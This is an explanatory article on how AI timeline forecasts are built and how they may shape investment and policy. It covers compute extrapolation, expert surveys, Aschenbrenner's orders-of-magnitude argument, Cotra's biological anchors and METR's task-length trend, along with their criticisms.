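# How forecasts that extrapolate AI progress shape investment and policy

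## What is an extrapolative AI forecast, and how could it influence a decision?

An extrapolative forecast estimates when a measured trend will cross a threshold, assuming the trend continues. In AI forecasts, the trend is usually growth in the computing power used to train AI systems or in the length of the tasks those systems can finish. The threshold is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. People in the field call an estimate of when such a milestone will arrive a "timeline". A careful timeline is a probability distribution over years, but people mostly cite a single year, often the median, by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

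AI safety researchers, government officials and investors now read forecasts of this kind, some of which put AGI as early as 2027. It is hard to show that the forecasts changed what these readers did, because AI systems that anyone could try became available in the same years and may also have influenced them.

### From a trend to a date

If a quantity stands at x today and multiplies by g every year, it reaches a threshold X after log(X/x) / log(g) years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. If AGI needed a thousand times the computation of today's largest training run, fourfold growth would reach that level in five years and sixfold growth in a little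 under four.

The growth rate matters, but people have measured it, unlike the threshold. If growth is fourfold a year, each factor of ten in disagreement about the threshold moves the date by about twenty months. One influential model uses the human brain's computing capacity as a reference point, and estimates of that capacity differ by several factors of ten.

A scaling law is an empirical formula relating a model's error to the computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used to train it. In its simplest form, the error equals a constant times C^(−b), where C is computation. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the remaining error by about 11%. This relationship has held over many tenfold increases. But the error is in predicting text, and the formula doesn't indicate how low it would have to be to amount to AGI.

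Effective compute is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses ten times the computation, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Forecasters can use this measure to include better methods in the trend, but outsiders struggle to track the efficiency gains because companies keep many of their techniques secret.

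### Surveys, markets and stories

Extrapolation is one of several ways to forecast when AI will reach a milestone. Sarma and colleagues sort the quantitative methods into expert surveys, crowd forecasting and prediction markets, compute-centric models, and empirical trend extrapolation, and they also cover scenario analysis. (Language models drafted most of their text and people checked it, so it is more useful as a guide to the literature than as new evidence.) Here, "extrapolative forecast" covers both compute-centric models and empirical trend extrapolation. A compute-centric model estimates how much computation a milestone requires and projects when someone will be able to afford it. Empirical trend extrapolation extends a series of measurements, such as test scores, and relies less on a theory of what drives them.

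An expert survey asks AI researchers for their probabilities without prescribing how to reach them. A prediction market pays people for accurate forecasts, while platforms such as Metaculus encourage accuracy with scoring rules instead of money. According to RAND, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. To be able to settle its questions, a platform replaces AGI with concrete tests. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the tests for "weak" AGI, which include solving the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Such narrow tests are easier to pass than most definitions of AGI, so the forecast dates are earlier. Real-money markets are also weaker on distant questions because bettors' capital sits idle until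 the question is settled.

A narrative scenario tells one possible future step by step. The best-known, *AI 2027*, shows how much the categories overlap. In a forum post introducing the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*, Manuel quotes its writers, who list trend extrapolations first among their inputs, ahead of wargames and expert feedback. Defenders of the format argue that detail forces critics to say which step they reject. Skeptics answer that a story can be implausible even when each step is plausible. They have a point, because a story with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of being right in full.

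### How a definition moves the date

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Respondents asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, gave a median estimate of 2047. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median estimate was 2116.

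An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive with the first or soon after. Yet the forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so RAND's summary cannot be right to attribute the gap to full automation of labor requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they mention two differences in the questionnaire. Only the machine-intelligence question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And the labor question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, plus a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate may well answer with a later year.

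Even with the definition fixed, the answer depends on how the question is asked. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached 50% at 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning such answers into one curve takes judgment calls, first in fitting a distribution to each person's three points and then in combining the distributions. For a rough extrapolation, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the way to human level their field had come during their time in it, then projected that rate forward without acceleration, which gave a median of 19 years.

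The next round was taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Both medians moved earlier but remained far apart, at 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The article also relays a warning that the 1,580 respondents probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, whose researchers publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an older poll that put even odds at 2040 to 2050.

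Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a standing panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records on ordinary forecasting questions. It defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Although this definition excludes physical work and allows a high cost, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance, so a forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would not reach even odds of AGI until some years after 2050. By contrast, the self-selected volunteers in AI Futures Project's *Forecast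 how AI will progress in 2026* had a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

Some forecasts of AGI do not define it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and does not define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction a year later. Forecasts can also differ in the stage they predict. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. Under this distinction, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

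80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and found that none looked especially reliable, but that all five had in recent years shortened their estimates of the time until AGI.

### The readers and the documents

AI safety researchers use timelines to judge which projects can finish in time to be useful. Officials want to know how much warning they have. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they believed they had. This suggests that a forecast can matter to policy, at least in an exercise. Investors can profit if a forecast is right, and for a while they can also profit if other investors merely believe it.

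The documents these readers had in front of them came out in quick succession:

- **January 2020.** Jared Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws for language models.
- **July 2020.** Ajeya Cotra, at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the computation needed for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution from biological yardsticks such as the brain. Her median is about 2050; in 2022 she moves it to about 2040.
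- **June 2023.** Tom Davidson extends the approach to AI that speeds up AI research.
- **June 2024.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* argues from growth in effective compute that AGI is plausible by 2027.
- **March 2025.** METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes a trend in time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time.
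- **April 2025.** Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors publish *AI 2027*. Late in the year Kokotajlo's own estimate moves back to about 2030.
- **April 2026.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, turn earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, goes from late 2029 to mid-2028.
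- **November 2026.** A new METR report prompts another round of revisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complains that people who quote timelines often have different milestones in mind.

### Four ways to connect a forecast with a decision

A minister might read one of these forecasts in June and announce a large AI program in September. The forecast may have influenced the decision, but the sequence could also have other explanations.

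In the simplest case, the forecast caused the decision. The minister had thought AGI was decades away, read the argument and changed course. Even then, the date alone did not determine the program, because two people who accept the same forecast may want opposite things. As Sarma and colleagues point out, someone can also know that an event has a 20% chance of happening without knowing much about whether a given action would change that chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a related flaw in conditional forecasts: predicting how the economy will do if a party wins an election is different from predicting how its victory would affect the economy.

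A forecast can also work as a shared plan. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, and the American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. This is a clear example of reflexivity, which occurs when belief in a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. A company that expects its suppliers and rivals to act on such a forecast has reason to do the same, even if it is unsure whether the forecast is true.

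Alternatively, the minister may have already wanted the program and used the forecast to justify it. Companies may do the same. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their forecasts and spending support each other, though neither is independent evidence.

The last possibility is that the forecast and the decision have a common cause. The minister and the forecaster may both have spent the spring using a new AI model and independently reached the same conclusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention the sudden usefulness and popularity of coding agents, AI systems that write software largely on their own, when they explain why their views shifted. An investor could notice the same thing without reading their work.

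A minister might cite a forecast in a speech because it persuaded them or because they wanted to justify a decision they would have made anyway, so the citation alone does not show that the forecast influenced the decision. Better evidence includes whether the minister decided before or after seeing the forecast, what the minister does when the forecast changes, and what comparable people who paid no attention to it decided.

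| Connection | Order of events | When the forecast changes | Comparable actors who ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast causes decision | Forecast, then a change of mind visible in private records | The decision changes too | They decide differently |
| Shared plan | Forecast, then many actors adopt the same dates or targets | Actors move once they expect others to move | They come under pressure to fall into line |
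| Justification | Drafts, budgets or lobbying come before the forecast | The decision stays and its defenders find another source | They decide alike if their interests are alike |
| Common cause | A visible advance in AI comes before both | The decision stays unless AI itself has changed | They decide alike |

Real decisions will often mix these. A forecast might set the size or date of a program that was coming anyway. The evidence for that would be a number or deadline that the decision-maker could have got only from the forecast.

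It is easiest to tell whether a forecast influenced a decision when the forecast is revised in a way that visible AI progress does not explain. In November and December 2025, four companies released leading new models within 25 days, around the time that Kokotajlo's estimate was moving later. Anyone who relaxed a plan that winter because of the new estimate was following the forecast, since the model releases were no reason to relax it. The April 2026 revision is a smaller example, because part of it came from METR's switch to a new version of its measurements, which made the trend steeper without any change in the AI systems.

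## How does counting orders of magnitude produce a date for AGI?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated when AGI would arrive by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. His essay series *Situational Awareness* calculates how many OOMs of effective compute separated a weak language model from a strong one and estimates when the industry will have added about as many again. He assumes that the second addition will improve models as much as the first did. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), a news summary of the series, pointed out that he was also an AI investor and so stood to gain if readers came to share his view.

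### Where the five OOMs come from

The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, starts with OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). Training GPT-2 took about 4×10^21 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and training GPT-4 took between 8×10^24 and 4×10^25. Aschenbrenner puts the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Better algorithms added another 1 to 2 OOMs, so effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between the two models.

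He then extends two trends. The computation used to train leading models had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half. Half an OOM is a factor of 3.2, so this is slower than the fourfold to sixfold growth in RAND's review. Algorithms had improved at about the same pace. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell by about 0.5 OOM a year. An estimate for language models was similar but had wider error bars.

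Together the trends add one OOM a year, which multiplies effective compute by 10,000 over four years. Yet Aschenbrenner expects a factor of about 100,000, or five OOMs, by the end of 2027. His range is three to six OOMs, with two or three from computing power and one to three from algorithms. His best guess for algorithms is two, so a total of five seems to need three from computing power. He calls two from computing power "very likely" but three only "plausible".

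Most of the difference comes from the dates. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than five years before the end of 2027, and 0.5 OOM a year over that period comes to 2.7 OOMs. So his five OOMs are close to the trend, but over a longer period than the "four years" he mentions. Three OOMs, the low end of his range, would be a smaller increase than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the argument for an equally large jump in ability would no longer apply.

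The table shows how the date moves if AGI arrives when effective compute reaches a fixed level above GPT-4, counting from August 2022.

| Growth from computing power and algorithms | AGI needs 5 OOMs | AGI needs 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM a year each | August 2027 | August 2029 |
| One of them halves to 0.25 | Spring 2029 | Late 2031 |
| Both halve | August 2032 | August 2036 |

Halving either rate delays AGI by only about 20 months. But if Aschenbrenner is right that growth will slow sharply after the early 2030s, the later dates in the table are too early. He expects about ten OOMs this decade and much slower growth afterward, because spending will be near the limit of what companies or countries can afford, chips will already be fully specialized for AI, and most of the available talent will already work in the field. If AGI requires more OOMs than the current boom can supply, he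 writes, it might be a long way out. This is why he thinks forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. If the unknown threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a wide range of OOMs, a decade that covers ten of them should get a large share of the probability.

He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but attaches no probability to that date. He says the error bars are large and thinks the single most likely year is later in the decade.

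### From a schoolchild to a colleague

Aschenbrenner translates OOMs into abilities by comparing the models to children of different ages. He puts GPT-2 roughly at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-schooler. He argues that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would lead to models that outperform people with PhDs.

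Aschenbrenner adds a third kind of progress, "unhobbling," which means removing obvious obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, letting a model work through a math problem step by step instead of answering at once can help as much as a more than tenfold increase in computation. METR found that the same underlying GPT-4 model completed 5% of its agent tasks in raw form, 20% with the training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later training and better tools. Gains like these are hard to express in OOMs, so Aschenbrenner leaves them out of the five OOMs he counts. He expects them to turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee, who can learn how a company works, use a computer and spend weeks on a project.

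The largest of these gains would come from letting a model think for longer. Aschenbrenner equates a person's thinking with about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of thought. Months of work would take millions of tokens, about four OOMs more. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace one OOM of training. If language models behaved the same way, four OOMs of thinking would be worth about three of training, or more than half of the five he had already counted. Models that think for longer did start to appear in 2024, so this was one of the essay's better predictions.

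The comparison with a child is the weakest step. Scaling laws predict a model's error on text, not its school grade. Aschenbrenner based the high-schooler label mainly on exams and math competitions, where GPT-4 beat most teenagers. But he acknowledged that GPT-4 couldn't work independently on a project for a day, as most teenagers can. Its equivalent age therefore depends on the measure, since it was nearly an adult on exams but much younger at sustained work. Three labels chosen after the fact also can't show how much further along the same line an AI researcher would be.

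Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to expect models to keep improving. First, scaling improves performance predictably on tasks as well as on predicting text. OpenAI showed a consistent trend in performance on coding problems over six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computation. Second, people who expected progress to stop have been wrong before. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%, and the researchers thought that improving this by scaling alone would be impractical. A year later the best models solved 50%, and by 2024 more than 90%. Both are good reasons, but they don't indicate whether a model that can do an AI researcher's job is five OOMs beyond GPT-4 or eight.

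His definition of AGI also shifts. In one place it is AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and in another it is AI that can automate basically all jobs that people could do remotely. The first definition is narrower, and AI could plausibly meet it years earlier.

### Biological Anchors: taking the threshold from the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate the threshold directly. ("TAI" is transformative AI, her term for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution.) Hers is a compute-centric model, so the date is when someone can afford the training. With the methods of 2020, the requirement is

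training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. K·P^α is the number of episodes of that length the model must learn from, which rises with its number of parameters, P.

The estimate of F is based on the human brain. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance. Cotra used ten times that figure because she assumed AI designs would be less efficient. She considered values of H from one second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the compute required ranges from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending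 on H.

She mixed these estimates with others, including one based on the computation in a single human lifetime and one based on the whole of evolution. For the evolution estimate, she estimated that nervous systems had existed for about 10^16 seconds and that all the animals alive at any time together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second, a total of 10^41 FLOP. She gave almost no weight to requirements below about 10^23 FLOP, the amount that a game-playing system had used in 2019, because a company would probably have built transformative AI already if that were enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

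If the brain estimate makes F ten times too low, the training requirement is too low by 10^1.8, or about 60 times, because Cotra assumes that parameters grow in proportion to F and that the training data needed grows with about the 0.8 power of the parameters. With effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, about the pace she expected, that error makes the forecast date a little over three years too early. The horizon matters even more, since going from 10^31 to 10^38 takes over twelve years at the same pace. It would take about half a century or more if growth fell to the 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade that Aschenbrenner gives for Moore's Law.

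Cotra's allowance for inefficiency was a weak guess. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* noticed that she had based it on comparing, for example, a dialysis machine with a kidney and a solar panel with a leaf. Most of these comparisons had little to do with how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out in the final average, and keeping only the brain estimate with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The serious mistake was in the growth rate. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, relying mainly on a single paper about image recognition, while later measurements showed about 200%. With that and some smaller corrections, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A gap of twelve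 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to cross at the lower rate and under 12 at the higher one.

The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. Starting from GPT-4's training computation, adding the one or two OOMs of algorithmic progress since GPT-2 and then Aschenbrenner's five OOMs gives roughly 10^31 to 4×10^32 FLOP using methods from around 2020. This is at the bottom of Cotra's brain-based range, which corresponds to a model that can learn from short episodes. So Aschenbrenner is in effect assuming that AGI won't need much training on tasks that take months or years to show results, or that unhobbling will make up for the lack of such training. He also expects much faster algorithmic progress than Cotra does, which accounts for most of the remaining difference.

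Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who expected AI sooner, rejected Cotra's whole method, in part because he thought a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that most of his criticism concerns assumptions her report explicitly doesn't make. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends using her numbers more modestly, as limits on when transformative AI is likely to arrive. That is the better defense, but the limits are only as accurate as the growth rates used to calculate them, and the mistaken growth rate made AI look further away than it was.

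### Do the trends depend on each other?

Aschenbrenner's second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, extends the forecast beyond AGI. He estimates that by 2027 the industry will have tens of millions of AI chips, enough to produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips could produce as many tokens as well over 100 million people. After setting aside half the chips for experiments, he still estimates about 100 million automated researchers. If they sped up algorithmic progress tenfold, they would make a decade of progress, about five orders of magnitude, in a year.

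The 100 million automated researchers would have to share the computing power needed for experiments, which Aschenbrenner considers the most important bottleneck. He repeats an objection from his friend James Bradbury that adding researchers isn't enough. Tens of thousands of academics contribute little to the leading models, and Bradbury thinks this is because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other problems and didn't know the companies' methods. He also argues that automated researchers could test ideas on small models and avoid wasteful bugs, and that he needs only a tenfold speedup from about a million times more labor. He cites a rumor that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but didn't pull far ahead in algorithms.

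The same bottleneck affects the date of AGI, because it means the two 0.5s in the sum aren't independent. Companies discover better algorithms by running experiments, so slower growth in computing power would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Some algorithmic improvements also save more computing power at larger scale. Aschenbrenner's example is a better balance between model size and training data, which reduced the computing power needed by a factor of three at GPT-3's size and by more for larger models. Both trends also depend on the same investors. If money became scarce, the middle row of the table of dates, where only one rate halves, would be less likely than the bottom row, where both do. Conversely, a model that helps with research could speed up algorithmic progress and attract more investment. Because the two trends tend to speed up or slow down together, very early and very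 late dates are both more likely than they would be if the trends were independent.

### Can the growth continue?

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner works out what the computing trend would require. He measures clusters, the groups of chips that train a single model, in equivalents of the H100, then a leading Nvidia chip.

| Year | Chips in the largest cluster | Its cost | Its power | Annual AI investment worldwide | Power for all AI, compared with US electricity production |
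|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

Most of this growth has to come from spending. If chips deliver about 35% more computation per dollar each year, as he assumes, spending on the largest cluster must grow about 2.3-fold a year to maintain the trend.

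Aschenbrenner expects AI revenue to justify the investment. OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024, and he extends this trend "very naively" to project that a large technology company will reach $100 billion a year from AI in mid-2026. In support, he notes that if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for AI, Microsoft would take in about $140 billion a year. But he draws the trend from two data points at one company and applies it to companies the size of Microsoft and Google. He also compares his forecast of $1 trillion a year in AI investment by 2027, about 3% of US GDP, with earlier investment booms. British railway investment in the 1840s totaled about 40% of one year's GDP, and telecom companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001. These cases show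 that investors will put up such sums, though many of them lost heavily when the booms ended.

He considers power the tightest physical limit. A 100 GW cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity generation, which had grown barely 5% in a decade. He proposes using natural gas to power it. The gas fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough to generate almost 150 GW, and about 1,200 new wells could supply the largest cluster. Forty rigs could drill them in less than a year, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build. He concludes that the obstacles are "entirely self-made", meaning climate commitments, permits and environmental reviews. His arithmetic shows that the fuel exists, but his case is less convincing on time, because self-made obstacles can still delay the cluster, and he also says that power, land and permits already took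 longer to secure than chips.

He worries less about chips. In 2024, AI used less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips. By 2030, AI would need four times TSMC's entire 2024 capacity for such chips, and TSMC had taken five years to double its capacity. The company would have to build dozens of factories at about $20 billion each, and the supply of memory and of the packaging that connects it to the chips would have to grow too.

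Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, so the 2027 date doesn't depend on the largest numbers in the table. He expects the trillion-dollar cluster to run superintelligence, or to serve as a fallback if AGI turns out to be harder to build. A power shortage in 2029 would therefore affect the fallback more than the 2027 forecast.

Data could run out sooner. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Training on the same text again helps at first, but after about 16 repetitions it adds almost nothing. Aschenbrenner accepts that progress might stall here, but he expects companies to find a way around the problem, because people learn far more from working through a textbook slowly than a model does from a single pass. AlphaGo, the first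 program to beat the world's best Go players, began with human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself millions of times. The analogy is encouraging but incomplete, because much office work has no outcome as clear as a win in Go.

Kannegieter (2024), in the legal and security site Lawfare, objected that the essay's claim about AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The objection seems fair for the physical limits, since most of the supporting numbers are what Aschenbrenner calls back-of-the-envelope estimates. The main outside forecast he cites for total spending came from AMD, which sells AI chips.

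### The Project

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over AGI development once officials see the same trends. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, prompted by frightening demonstrations or the discovery that China has stolen AI secrets. The leading companies would then merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, under an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

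He describes his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, but he spends most of the chapter arguing that the project is necessary. He thinks startups can't protect their work from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should control what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thinks competing companies would struggle to slow down for safety when a delay of a few months might matter. His main precedents are the Manhattan Project, which didn't begin in earnest until two years after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, and the sudden response to Covid in March 2020.

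*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that most military technologies have not resembled the atomic bomb, and asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. It would probably struggle to do so with the software that turns a model into an agent, because a few engineers at a startup built an effective version in a few months. The case for a secret project is therefore weaker if much of the progress comes from unhobbling, and stronger if progress depends on giant clusters, which are much harder to copy.

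The project also supports the forecast. Aschenbrenner is unsure exactly how the money will flow once a company's AI revenue passes $100 billion, but suggests that, if nothing else, national security could lead a government to pay for the largest cluster. The predictions in the last rows of his table would then come true partly because officials had accepted the argument for them.

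## How are trends in task length turned into a forecast?

Aschenbrenner had to guess how orders of magnitude turn into abilities, which he did by comparing language models with schoolchildren. METR's time horizon expresses ability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. Forecasters extend the trend until it reaches the length of tasks in a job they care about, such as programming. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," as quoted in Transformer's critical essay *Against the METR graph*.

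### Timing people, then testing AI

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

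To measure these lengths, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and timed them, for more than 2,500 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

Each AI then attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Longer tasks are harder for AI too, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic, to each AI's results:

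p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. METR chooses the h and β that best match each AI's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the AI succeeds at 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. This gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

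A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

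Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against the AI's release date and fits a straight line to the points. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The slope corresponds to the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### From two hours to a working month

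Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, 167 hours, as their threshold, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Going from 2-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes log2(167/2), or about 6.4, doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach the threshold. The result depends heavily on which past period is used to estimate the doubling time.

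METR (2026) made that choice harder in January, when it released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, it fell to 89 days. The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the original GPT-4's estimated horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raising GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214.

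| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 2 to 167 hours | Date, counting from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend since 2019 | 45 months | January 2029 |
| 4 months | Roughly the trend since 2023, new tasks | 26 months | June 2027 |
| 3 months | Trend since 2024, new tasks | 19 months | November 2026 |

Kwa and colleagues' own central estimate was mid-2029, somewhat later than the date in the first row, because o3 was already above the long-run line. Their 80% interval was about two years wide but covered only noise in the data. It left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

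### How much weight can the curve bear?

METR has published much of the statistical criticism itself. Its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) examined other reasonable ways to fit the curve and found that most of them lower the newest models' 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours but occasionally failed very easy tasks. A logistic curve can only fit such failures by becoming flatter, which lengthens the estimated 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better.

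Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available online cut the same model's horizon to about seven hours. Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, and correcting for this might lower the top horizons by 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

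These errors are large for a measurement but change a forecast only slightly. Cutting a horizon by 30% removes half a doubling, which delays the date when the horizon reaches one month by two months at the faster pace. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, but even that can move a horizon only by a factor of two either way, or one doubling. It would be a more serious problem if a doubling meant something different for short tasks than for long ones.

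Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it does. In October 2026 the two Berkeley statisticians reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, the same for every AI, that can bend but never fall:

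log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log t)

The number α is the AI's ability. The fitted f, which relates task length to difficulty, is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs than two-minute ones. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's plot.

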